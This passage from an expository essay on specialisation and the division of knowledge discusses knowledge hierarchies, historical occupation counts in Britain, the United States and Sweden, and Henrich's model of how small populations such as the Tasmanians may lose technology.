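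Suppose the expert costs 1,000 a day, so a question that takes a tenth of a day costs 100. Each training course costs 15 per worker per day, spread over the years the worker stays. With one course a worker can solve 60% of problems, with two 80%, with three 90% and with four 95%. Two courses cost 30, and sending the other 20% of problems to the expert costs another 20, for a total of 50. One course would cost 15 + 40 = 55, and three would cost 45 + 10 = 55, so two courses cost the least. The table shows how the best choice changes if training gets cheaper or questions get quicker to answer, with the expert's daily cost unchanged.

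| Case | Best training | Problems workers solve | Workers per expert | Cost per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 courses | 80% | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Courses cost half as much | 3 courses | 90% | 100 | 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 |
| Questions take half as long | 1 course | 60% | 50 | 15 + 20 = 35 |

Both changes save money, but one produces workers who know more and the other workers who know less. The last row also shows that easier communication need not let each expert help more people, because each answer takes half as long but there are twice as many questions.

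*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses who can look up medical information can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace by themselves because consulting their governments took so long, and they lost that power when communication became fast.

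They tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, using interviews with plant managers and separate records of each firm's software. Some of this software makes information easier to get. One kind puts a firm's records of orders, stocks and machine failures into a single system, and another helps workers design and make parts. Internal networks, by contrast, mainly make it easier to consult head office.

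The results for plant managers fit the theory well. Those with the shared records had more say over investment, hiring and new products, and those with internal networks had less. The results for shop-floor workers support only half of the theory. Workers with design software had more control over their work, as predicted, but the effect of internal networks on them was too weak to distinguish from chance. The survey measured who makes decisions, which is not quite the same as who knows what.

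Firms that already trusted their managers may have been quicker to buy the software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP has its headquarters, because firms further away were less likely to have a shared records system. The result held up, but in one version the estimated effect was about ten times as large as in the simple comparison, with a wide margin of error. This gives more reason to believe the direction of the effect than its size.

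Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, use the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that such a hierarchy raises the output of legal services by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting the theory to the data, so it depends on the theory being roughly right about how lawyers work together.

### Do groups find the right arrangement?

The theory describes the best arrangement, but people may not find it. In *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested whether they do, using 168 students in Frankfurt in 56 groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every member chose, without talking to the others, whether to be a worker or a manager and whether to have "orange" or "silver" knowledge. Knowledge cost nothing, but nobody could have both kinds.

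Each worker then faced 100 abstract problems, which anyone with the right colour of knowledge solved automatically. The group earned 10 points for each solved problem and lost 25 when a worker asked for help. Managers had no problems of their own and could only help.

In half of the groups, 75 of every 100 problems were orange. The best plan was for all three members to be workers with orange knowledge, which earned 3 × 75 × 10 = 2,250 points. A manager with silver knowledge and two workers with orange knowledge would solve all 200 of their problems but earn only 2,000 − 50 = 1,950 points. In the other half, 55 of every 100 problems were orange, so three workers earned only 1,650 points, and the hierarchy was better because it still earned 1,950.

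In the first round, 93% of groups had no sensible arrangement. By the last round, 64% of the groups that needed a hierarchy had adopted one, and 71% of those that needed three workers had adopted that arrangement. About a fifth of the groups in each half were still uncoordinated. Only 46% of the groups that needed a hierarchy and 61% of those that needed three workers kept to the best arrangement throughout the last five rounds.

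Some groups settled on the wrong arrangement and stayed there. Two groups kept a manager they did not need, although the manager could have raised everybody's pay by becoming a worker. When explaining their choices afterwards, more than half of the participants in groups with the wrong arrangement described the outcome as efficient. They seem not to have known there was anything to fix. However, the reward for fixing it was only 1.50 euros.

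Klockmann and colleagues think their results are evidence against Becker and Murphy, since groups found the hierarchy about as often as they found the simpler arrangement. But Becker and Murphy claim that coordination costs rise with the number of specialists, and every group here had three members. The instructions also used the words "worker" and "manager", which probably gave participants a hint. The experiment is better evidence that people can take a long time to discover a good division of knowledge, even with only two kinds to divide and when learning is free. Most firms avoid part of this difficulty because an owner assigns the roles, but the owner may be wrong about which roles the firm needs.

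### Relying on claims one cannot check

In the laboratory, silver knowledge always solved a silver problem, but outside it, a patient or a junior engineer who asks an expert usually cannot tell whether the answer is right. The American philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can still be rational to believe the expert. He held that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that somebody else does. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs.

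Hardwig thought that experts depend on one another in the same way. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone because it needed too many specialities and too many years of work. Suppose one physicist knows that the detector was working, another knows what it recorded, and a third knows what follows if both of them are right. Hardwig thought that either the third physicist knows the result without having all the evidence, or only the group knows it. The knowledge depends on trust in both cases, but he suggested that the second might be easier to accept because it keeps the idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

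People still have to decide which experts to trust. Hayek's remark that relying on experts shifts the difficulty to choosing them applies to patients as much as to planners. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence a layperson can use: how well rival experts argue, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their record. Goldman put most weight on the record because laypeople can sometimes check it. For example, most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the day an expert predicted. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have all copied the same source.

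Credentials let patients rely on the judgement of examiners, who at least have the training to assess a surgeon. Patients find it hard to tell whether a surgeon's advice is sound, but they can easily check whether the surgeon is on the medical register. However, an exam passed twenty years ago is little evidence that a surgeon can perform the latest operation, and a profession that controls its own register may use it to keep out competitors as well as incompetent practitioners.

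Standards let people use products without knowing all that their makers and testers know. A builder who buys cable with a safety mark does not need to know how the insulation behaves in a fire, because a testing laboratory has already tested it. Standards also let manufacturers make parts that fit together without consulting each other. An M8 nut made in one country fits an M8 bolt made in another because both makers use the same diameter and thread.

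*Modular design* applies this idea to a whole product. The designers split it into parts and fix in advance how the parts connect, so that the people working on one part can ignore the insides of the others. If twelve engineers are designing a machine in which any part may affect any other, 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of engineers may need to talk. If they divide the machine into three modules with four engineers each, there are 6 pairs within each module and 3 connections between modules, for a total of 21.

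Becker and Murphy observe that scholars tend to choose specialities that limit how much they need to consult others. A historian who studied only a few years, for example, would constantly have to consult specialists in the years on either side, so historians tend to choose longer periods that make sense by themselves.

Modular design works only if the connections between modules capture how the parts affect one another. The Kodak groups whose camera parts did not fit had divided the work without keeping the connections fixed. But fixed connections can hinder improvements that require changing two modules at once. Engineers who work on only one module may never notice such improvements, and making them takes someone who understands both modules well enough to redesign the connection.

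## Did specialisation grow as technology advanced?

In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe gave the classic account of where full-time specialists came from. He argued that the first cities differed from any village because some of their people did not produce their own food. These craftsmen, transport workers, merchants, officials and priests lived on the surplus that farmers grew. Childe thought most people in these cities probably still farmed.

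The size of the food surplus limits how many people can do work other than farming. If each farmer grows enough for 1.1 people, ten farmers can support one specialist, so at most one person in eleven can stop farming. If each farmer grows enough for five people, four out of five can. On this account, farming has to improve before there can be large numbers of specialists.

Archaeologists have mostly disputed the "full-time" part of Childe's claim. Waste from a pottery workshop indicates how much the potters made, but not whether they also farmed. At Ejutla in southern Mexico, Gary Feinman and Linda Nicholas found that people made shell ornaments for exchange in ordinary houses, where they could have fitted the work around other jobs. Skilled craft is also older than cities. Smiths at Varna, in what is now Bulgaria, made fine gold ornaments about a thousand years before the first Mesopotamian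 cities, though nobody knows whether they had other work.

In 1987 Elizabeth Brumfiel and Timothy Earle distinguished independent specialists, who made goods for whoever wanted them, from attached specialists, who worked for a ruler or other patron. A goldsmith attached to a court might be highly specialised without making anyone else better off, so having full-time specialists need not mean that a society had become more productive. Full-time specialists are also a poor test of whether a settlement was a city, though Childe was right that a large non-farming population needs a farm surplus.

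### Watchmakers in England

For later centuries, historians can count occupations in written records. Soumaya Keynes (2026), a *Financial Times* columnist, describes research based on British court records in a column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic as *هل ينهي الذكاء الاصطناعي قروناً من «التخصص»؟* ("Will AI end centuries of specialisation?"). The researchers found that the single trade of watchmaker in 1550 had become dozens of trades two hundred years later, including watch engraver, watch gilder and watch-spring maker.

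Keynes does not name the researchers, but they are probably Chilosi, Lecce and Wallis (2025), who measure specialisation from job titles in *Smithian growth in Britain before the Industrial Revolution, 1500-1800*. The job titles come from registered wills, which in England went through the church courts. They treat a new title as a sign of a new job. If early wills mention only watchmakers and later ones also mention watch gilders, the trade has presumably split.

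Campop's *Male occupational descriptors in testamentary documents* explains that wills and other probate papers often give a man's occupation. They contain much less information about women's work, and men with nothing to leave seldom made wills, so historians learn least from them about the poorest trades.

Chilosi and colleagues conclude that by 1800 the division of labour in Britain was more than two and a half times as advanced as in the early sixteenth century. It advanced most in English manufacturing, especially the mechanical trades, and much less in Wales and Scotland. Specialisation was most intensive in Middlesex, the county next to the City of London.

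Watches also became much cheaper. Equitable Growth quotes a study by the economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, who used the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches recorded in London criminal trials between 1685 and 1810. Real prices fell by 1.3% a year in nearly all categories, or about 73% over a century. Smith had suggested that the fall might be as much as 95%. Finer division of the work probably contributed, but so did inventions such as the balance spring, which made portable watches reasonably accurate and gave the trade a new part to make, and we can't tell from prices alone how much each contributed.

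### Job titles in the United States

The most detailed count, in *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor* (Carollo, Cohen and Huang, 2025), covers a period of much faster technical change. It uses the American census, which from 1860 asked both men and women for their "profession, occupation, or trade". People could answer in their own words, and in 1870 the census office told enumerators to avoid "unmeaning terms".

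The census answers contained about ten million different strings, many of them misspellings. Carollo and colleagues removed punctuation and small words, corrected common errors and shortened very rare titles, so that "labor economist" became "economist" if fewer than 100 people in the dataset used the longer title. That left about 30,000 titles, which they reduced to about 10,000 by hand, merging pairs such as "salesman" and "saleswoman". They could give a standard title to more than 95% of workers in every census.

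They found 819 titles held by at least 100 people in 1860 and 6,438 in 1940. The number grew in all twelve sectors of the economy, and the table shows six of them.

| Sector | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 358 | 1,218 | 3,434 |
| Transport, communication and utilities | 131 | 414 | 1,115 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 66 | 224 | 1,106 |
| Professional services | 40 | 153 | 787 |
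| Mining | 9 | 75 | 346 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 51 | 106 | 340 |

Manufacturing gained by far the most titles. Mining and entertainment had the fastest percentage growth, but each started with fewer than ten titles. Agriculture grew most slowly, which fits Smith's point about seasonal work, and it had fewer titles in 1940 than in 1930.

In clothing, job titles such as glove maker and shirt maker gave way to cutter, presser, sewer and finisher, each covering one stage of the work. Other new titles, such as punch-press operator, came with new machines. A third group was administrative, and managers, clerks and sales staff rose from 7.5% of workers in 1860 to 23% in 1940. Smith had little to say about such people, but we would expect them from Becker and Murphy's account of coordination costs, because a firm that splits its work more finely needs more people to coordinate it.

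The eightfold rise in titles overstates how much the division of work changed. The workforce grew sevenfold over the same period, from 7.1 million to 50.2 million, while the cut-off for counting a title stayed at 100 people. A trade that employed one worker in 100,000 would have had 71 members in 1860 and 502 in 1940, so it would appear as a new title even if nobody's job had changed.

Carollo and colleagues also used measures that depend on how many people hold each title. One is a variety index,

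V = (√e₁ + √e₂ + … )²,

where each e is the share of workers with a particular title. Four titles that each cover a quarter of workers give V = 4. If one title covers 97% of workers and the other three cover 1% each, V is only about 1.65. This index also rose strongly, so the growth in specialisation was not just a matter of rare titles reaching the cut-off. Even in 1940, however, the 100 commonest titles covered about three-quarters of all workers. Twelve vague ones, such as "laborer", "clerk" and "helper", covered 20%, about the same share as in 1860, after a peak of 36% in 1870.

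A job title is only a proxy for what somebody does at work. To test how well titles reflect the work, Carollo and colleagues looked up about 2,000 of them in a 1939 government dictionary of occupations, assuming that jobs with more tasks take more words to describe. The average description was shorter in places and industries with a greater variety of titles. This is reasonable evidence that many titles go with narrow jobs. But because they used a single edition of the dictionary, a machinist has the same description in 1860 as in 1940, so they could not tell whether machinists took on more or fewer tasks over that period.

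### Old and new occupations in Sweden

Skoglund, Molinder and Enflo (2026) found in *What the history of (new) jobs can tell us* that more than 70% of Swedish employment today is in occupations whose core economic function already existed in the late nineteenth century. They used census and administrative records covering the whole Swedish population from 1880 to 2019, and put every occupation into a single detailed classification. Counting job titles instead makes it look as if work has changed almost completely.

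The two results are compatible because a new title may be only a new name for an old function or part of one. The results also differ because the teams built their categories differently. Carollo and colleagues did not merge synonyms such as "attorney" and "lawyer", so their count may be too high. The Swedish team used a scheme that historians developed to classify past occupations, which may make modern jobs look more familiar than they are. For example, nurses in 1890 and 2019 both cared for the sick, but much of what the 2019 nurse knew did not exist in 1890.

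Skoglund and colleagues divide new occupations into two kinds. *Smithian* occupations come from a finer division of labour, while *Schumpeterian* ones depend directly on a new technology. The second kind is named after the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how waves of technology destroy old kinds of work and create new ones. According to Keynes, the team used AI to give each occupation two scores on a five-point scale. Wholesale merchants and radiologists scored highly as Smithian, and computer programmers and electricians as Schumpeterian.

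They found that most new work is Smithian. Schumpeterian occupations stay small and unstable, and their workers get older on average, as one would expect when few young people join. Keynes gives the example of punched-card operators, who worked at the frontier of technology until computers no longer needed cards. Specialisation brings a larger earnings premium than technology or newness. Keynes adds that strongly Smithian occupations made up about 60% of all Swedish employment between 1990 and 2019, against about a third for strongly technological ones. These shares overlap, because some occupations score highly on both scales, and they include old occupations as well as new ones.

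The result depends on how researchers classify borderline cases. Radiology is a branch of medicine, so it makes sense to call radiologists Smithian, but there were none before the discovery of X-rays in 1895. The Smithian share would shrink if every occupation that could not exist without some modern invention counted as Schumpeterian. An American study that Keynes describes has a similar problem. It used a language model to sort new jobs and counted about a third of those created between 2011 and 2023 as technological, including wind-turbine installers. Both studies indicate that jobs built around a new machine are a minority of new work, but neither measures how many of the other new jobs technology made possible.

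### Which came first?

Smith argues that specialisation produces knowledge, while Becker and Murphy argue that each influences the other. Skoglund and colleagues emphasise a third route, in which technology creates the scale that specialisation depends on. A railway, for example, employs drivers and signalmen, but it also lets a factory sell to a whole country, which gives the factory enough customers to hire people who only cut collars.

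The American data provide some support for this route. Carollo and colleagues found that counties gained more job titles when their access to the rest of the domestic market improved, which happened mainly because of new railways. The effect was clear before 1910 but disappeared afterwards, when railway building had slowed. Population mattered even more. When a county's population grew by 1%, its number of titles grew by about 0.5%.

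A city has more job titles than a village partly because it has more people, just as it has more surnames, even if people in both divide their work in the same way. But in larger populations, workers were also spread more evenly across titles, which owes less to this effect. Among large cities, industries with bigger firms had slightly more titles, and if two industries employed the same number of people, the one with more and smaller firms had fewer. Big firms therefore seem to have increased the number of titles beyond the effect of a large market alone.

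Carollo and colleagues also found that industries and cities with more patents had more specialised workers. Since specialists may produce the patents, they looked for causes of invention that were unrelated to job titles. One was the opening of public libraries funded by Andrew Carnegie in many small towns, after which patenting rose. A 1% rise in patents linked to the libraries was associated with about 0.29% more job titles. But if the libraries also helped people learn specialised trades, this estimate would overstate the effect of patents. It is also uncertain because the libraries predicted patenting only weakly in this data.

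There is less evidence for Smith's own claim that specialisation produces knowledge. Chilosi and colleagues found that growth of the domestic market caused most of the increase in British specialisation before 1800, as Smith would have expected. Yet the places that specialised early were not the ones that later succeeded in industry, so finer division of labour was not enough to start an industrial revolution. If specialisation reliably led to invention, those places should have had a head start. Perhaps the inventions that mattered after 1800, such as better steam engines, drew on skills that earlier specialists did not have, or perhaps coal and cheap labour mattered more.

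Specialisation seems to go with higher output per worker. In 55 large American cities between 1910 and 1940, Carollo and colleagues found that a 1% increase in an industry's job titles went with about 0.2% more value added per worker, after allowing for city and firm size. On that estimate, doubling an industry's titles would go with about 16% more value added per worker. They say cause is hard to establish because specialisation, invention and market structure all depend on one another.

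### Have jobs gained tasks?

The sociologist Michelle Jackson argues in *The Division of Rationalized Labor* (2025) that many workers now do a wider range of tasks. Smith, Marx, Durkheim and Weber all expected specialised workers to do a narrower range, and she thinks they were wrong about this.

Jackson's first example is wire drawing, one of the jobs in Adam Smith's pin factory. Nobody today spends the whole day drawing wire for pins by hand. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists sixteen tasks for people who run wire-drawing machines. They cut rods to length, as Smith's workers might have done, but they also keep inventories, test the metal and repair equipment. Jackson also quotes a retired construction worker who remembered fifteen minutes of compulsory exercises every morning and growing demands for safety reports to government, insurers and owners.

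Stanford Sociology's *Specialization was supposed to simplify work* summarises her explanation. As researchers learned to predict bad outcomes, such as crime, illness and low test scores, employers and governments gave workers the job of preventing them. Police officers who once responded to crimes now also have to prevent them, and teachers have to spot pupils who are likely to fail. Each discovery about what affects these outcomes can add another task.

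These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody made an O*NET list for wire-drawers in 1776, and a patient observer might have found sixteen tasks then too. The modern category also covers people who shape many kinds of metal and plastic, so a single worker may not do everything on the list. The construction worker said that firms needed more people to produce all those reports, which sounds like a new specialism as much as extra duties for builders. But the American evidence of narrowing stops in 1940, and Jackson accepts that early industrial work may have developed much as Smith expected. Jobs could have narrowed while factories replaced workshops and widened again later.

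To settle the matter, researchers need to know what people in the same occupation did at different dates. In *What Did Workers Do?*, Hellberg and Molinder (2026) show that this is possible for periods before official task lists. They used a language model to extract tasks from Swedish newspaper job advertisements between the 1860s and the 1900s. Work became more mental and less physical. It also became more routine overall, as Marx had feared, but mainly because cooking and cleaning jobs declined, not because factories replaced artisans. The rise in routine work does not contradict Jackson, because a routine job may still include many different tasks and Jackson's argument is mostly about a later period.

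Even if Jackson is right about tasks, it does not follow that people know less about more things. A job can cover a narrow field but involve many tasks, or involve few tasks that apply to many fields. Smith's nail-making boys worked in a very narrow field, but each of them did every step of the job. Prony's calculators did almost nothing but add and subtract, yet their sums could have been for astronomy, navigation or tax. Some job titles, such as "presser", describe a task, while others, such as "radiologist", describe a field.

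A job can cover fewer subjects but involve more activities. Suppose a doctor treats ten conditions and must learn five activities for each, such as examining, testing and prescribing, which makes 10 × 5 = 50 things to learn. The doctor then gives up half of the conditions, but the hospital adds four activities, such as screening healthy people and explaining their risks. If the new activities differ for each condition, the doctor now has 5 × 9 = 45 things to learn, only slightly fewer than before. If they are the same for every condition, like filling in a standard form, the total is 5 × 5 + 4 = 29.

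The capacity claim is that some goods need more knowledge than one person can hold, so the total knowledge required matters more than the number of tasks. A wire-drawer may be able to learn all sixteen tasks in a few months, while a radiologist, who may have no more tasks, needs years to learn to read scans. Extra tasks still matter for specialists, because an hour that a doctor spends on forms is an hour less for keeping up with medicine.

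## Do small societies lose technology?

A craft survives only if people who know it teach others, as radiologists teach new radiologists to read scans. The population claim holds that small societies do this so badly that they lose technology. The bound N ≥ rK / k gives the minimum number of people needed to store a body of knowledge, but it assumes that they pass it on perfectly. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out what happens when they pass it on imperfectly.

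### Henrich's model

Suppose that N people learn to make fishing nets by copying the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than that person, because they misread what they see or forget a step. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

Two quantities describe the copying. A typical learner falls short of the best practitioner by α (alpha), and β (beta) measures how much learners differ from one another. Henrich assumed that results follow a Gumbel distribution, which is like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. In that case the best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the person they copied. Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

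β ln N − (α − 0.577β),

and it rises only if

N > exp(α/β − 0.577).

For example, if β is 1 and α is 8, the average learner ends up 7.42 units below the best practitioner. Among 4,000 learners, the best is 8.29 units above the average, so each generation is 0.87 units better than the last. Among 800 learners, the best is 6.68 units above the average, so each generation is 0.74 units worse.

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy, and the number of learners it needs rises very fast with difficulty.

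| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A small group can improve its easy skills while its hard ones fade. Differences between learners help because they occasionally produce a lucky improvement that others can copy.

N is the number of people who are learning a skill and can see one another's work, which may be far fewer or far more than live in one settlement. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He left out children, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and excluded the fifth of adults who were probably too old to learn new ones. That left about 800 learners for each skill, enough to maintain a skill of difficulty 7 but not 8.

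### What did the Tasmanians lose?

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets, sewn bark canoes and blades fixed to handles. Excavations at Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools became finer over the same period, which the model allows because they take less skill to make.

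Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up technologies they no longer needed in a cool maritime climate. Henrich replied by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is similar but harsher. The Fuegians had bows, several kinds of net, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change in skill per generation, so contact would probably have to explain most of the difference.

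The best-known critique disputes the record. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

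Part of this disagreement is about what the objects were like. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich described crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them. Another part is about what counts as a loss. Henrich listed things that Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" and thought either equally puzzling. But if Tasmanians never had boomerangs, they did not lose them, even if a larger population would have been more likely to invent them. The loss of fishing is also uncertain. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich objected that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop.

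Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on it, but added that one should consider everything that people used bone tools for. Wear marks suggest that Tasmanians used some of them to make warm clothing. Although the tools were easy to make, their disappearance may therefore mean that Tasmanians also lost the harder craft of making such clothing. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. On present evidence, Tasmanians clearly had few tools for a people in their climate, but it is much less certain how much technology they had lost.

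A clearer example of lost technology comes from the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu. Their first inhabitants must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but in the early twentieth century the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found islanders using flimsy bamboo catamarans that were no good for fishing, although they had the materials for better boats. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes, and were relearning how by the middle of the nineteenth century. Henrich accepted that Rivers's evidence is too limited to show whether population size was the cause.

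### How people learn

Vaesen and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that ancient people copied the best practitioner. Many studies of small societies find that children learn mainly from their parents. If everybody learned only from their parents, a large population would have no advantage, because nobody would seek out the best net-maker.

Henrich considered a mixture in which people copy the best practitioner a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. He found that this slows the change in skill but leaves the number of learners needed to maintain it unchanged. However, his formula assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss, since it gives no change when p is zero. If they lost as much skill as people who copy experts, and the spread of skill stayed the same, the number needed would rise steeply, making small societies more vulnerable. A skill with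 a difficulty of 4 needs 31 learners when everyone copies the best, but would need about 940 if half of them copied their parents.

In their reply, Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually learn the basics at home and later copy somebody better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but boys also learned hunting from great elephant hunters. Another study in the Congo Basin found that after the age of about 20, people changed the food taboos they had learned from their parents. These studies are good evidence that people do not copy only their parents, but they do not show how reliably people find the best person to copy.

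Even if skill declines, people may not give up a technology. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease, and then catches only 90. It may keep its nets, since it has fewer people to feed, or its members may practise more. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are all-or-nothing, since a group that forgets how to make bowstrings can no longer make working bows. Whether a technology fades slowly or vanishes therefore depends partly on how many of its parts are essential.

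### Do larger populations have more tools?

In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten farming and fishing societies in Oceania, and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues supported this finding in a larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which covered the tools that 40 farming and herding groups around the world used to get food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts, all measured on logarithmic scales. Rainfall and temperature, which they used to measure the risk of food shortages, explained no further variation.

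Most studies of hunter-gatherers have not found that population predicts toolkits. In an earlier sample of 20 groups, Mark Collard and colleagues found that climate and the productivity of the land predicted toolkits, but population did not. Vaesen and colleagues, who include Collard, count eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation, and say that only two found population had an effect. *Expanding the causal menu*, published in 2024, reports that among hunter-gatherers the risk of food running short predicts toolkits better than population density does.

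Henrich and colleagues have two good objections to this count. Several of the negative studies used the same or similar data, so they are not independent. The studies also treated groups in close contact as separate. One sample listed nine Shoshone groups in the western United States as distinct populations, although they intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures were also poor. For 15 groups in California and nearby, the studies' source matched the best available count only once, and for one group it gave 360 people instead of 3,900.

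Poor data cannot be the whole explanation, because Collard and colleagues used similar raw estimates for farmers and still found a strong effect. But many of the farming groups were much larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group, which had about 12,000 people. Errors that hide a difference between 400 and 900 people would matter far less between 900 and 900,000. Collard and colleagues also suggest that population may matter only above a certain size, or that hunter-gatherers may share information more freely.

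It is harder to tell why larger farming societies have more tools. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who have time to master difficult crafts. Neither of the two positive studies controlled for specialisation, so their results may reflect the division of knowledge, in which fewer people learn each craft but learn it better, rather than the larger pool of learners in Henrich's model.

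### Experiments with groups

Unlike archaeologists, experimenters can control who sees whose work. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game. Everyone saw how to make a simple tool that earned a little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could also see how well the others were doing and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool for good and fall back on the simple one, while larger groups more often kept both and improved them.

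This is good evidence that the mechanism can work when learners are free to choose whom they copy. We can learn little from it about how many people a real craft needs, because mastering the making of a fishing net takes far longer than mastering a computer game.

A 2019 experiment with paper planes, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had a different result. Planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four. The improvement with one was about the same as among people working alone. Participants with more planes to study had better ones available, but they may have had too much to remember to work out what made them good. Henrich's model assumes that learners always know whom to copy, however many candidates there are, but real learners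 have to spend time and attention finding out, which limits how much they gain from a larger population.

### Dividing knowledge among guilds

Henrich's model concerns one skill at a time. A society that wants to keep thousands of skills could have everyone learn all of them or divide them among specialists. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) compares these two options. In its model, a population splits into equal guilds, each with tools that no other guild knows. "Tools" here means any kind of know-how.

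Each member invents a new tool with a probability of 0.001 per period, and on average one invention in ten catches on. A guild with n members therefore gains 0.0001n tools per period. It loses each of its T tools with a probability of (0.002/n) × 1.001^T. More members make a loss less likely, but more tools make it more likely, because each person has more to remember and teach. Gains and losses balance when

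T × 1.001^T = 0.05n².

In a very small guild, the term 1.001^T is close to 1, so doubling the membership from 10 to 20 quadruples the number of tools from about 5 to about 20. The guild has twice as many inventors, and each tool has twice as many people to keep it from being lost. In a very large guild, memory becomes the limit, so doubling the membership from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of tools only from about 6,630 to 7,850. Splitting a large guild then increases the total number of tools, because each half has less to remember.

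The table applies this formula to 1,000 people, and then to the 200 who remain after a disaster that strikes every guild equally.

| Guilds | Members of each | Tools in total | Tools in total once only 200 people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,860 | 850 |
| 2 | 500 | 3,780 | 700 |
| 4 | 250 | 4,280 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,520 | 200 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,240 | 100 |

A population of 1,000 holds the most knowledge when it is divided into four guilds, about 50% more than when everybody learns everything. But after the disaster, the divided population keeps about a tenth of its knowledge, while the undivided one keeps 30%. The simulations, which include chance, gave similar results for ten guilds, with about 3,540 tools before the disaster and 170 after it.

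Small guilds can also lose tools without any disaster. In the simulations, a guild of 1,000 held between 2,766 and 2,964 tools over a long period, a guild of 100 held between 306 and 395, and a guild of ten sometimes had none. Ten guilds of 100 held more tools than one undivided population of 1,000 in a stable environment, but fewer on average when conditions changed often enough to make most tools useless for a time.

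The exact numbers depend on invented rates, and the model understates the risk of losing specialist knowledge. All its guilds are the same size, whereas a real society may have only two or three healers, and a real disaster can kill every member of one guild and spare another. On the other hand, nobody in the model can change guild, although people in a depleted society might well take up a craft it badly needed.

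Ben-Oren and colleagues' results suggest some remedies, although the paper does not list them. Having fewer and larger guilds makes each one safer, but some total knowledge is lost. In one version of the model, a guild that loses too much of its knowledge too quickly collapses, and its members join the surviving guilds. The number of guilds then settles at a level the population can sustain.

Contact with outsiders may also help small societies keep their technology. Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had a few thousand people at most, may have been too small to keep up its specialised way of life once its links with other Norse people weakened. They offer this as one possible explanation among several for the settlement's collapse.

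*Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) presents an earlier model of contact between populations. In the model, occasional migrants brought their home population's main technologies and set off a temporary burst of new combinations. Frequent migration raised the number of tools permanently. One population of 50 people had about 40,000 tools, while two isolated populations of 25 had about 8,000 in total.

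In this model, splitting people up sharply reduces what they know, whereas in the guild model it can increase what 1,000 people know. The models differ because Creanza and colleagues let any two major inventions combine into something useful and put no limit on memory, while people in the guild model have limited memories and never combine their tools. In a real economy, people have limited memories and can also combine inventions usefully, so specialists do best when they divide what they have to remember but still see enough of each other's work to combine it.

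### From islands to modern technology

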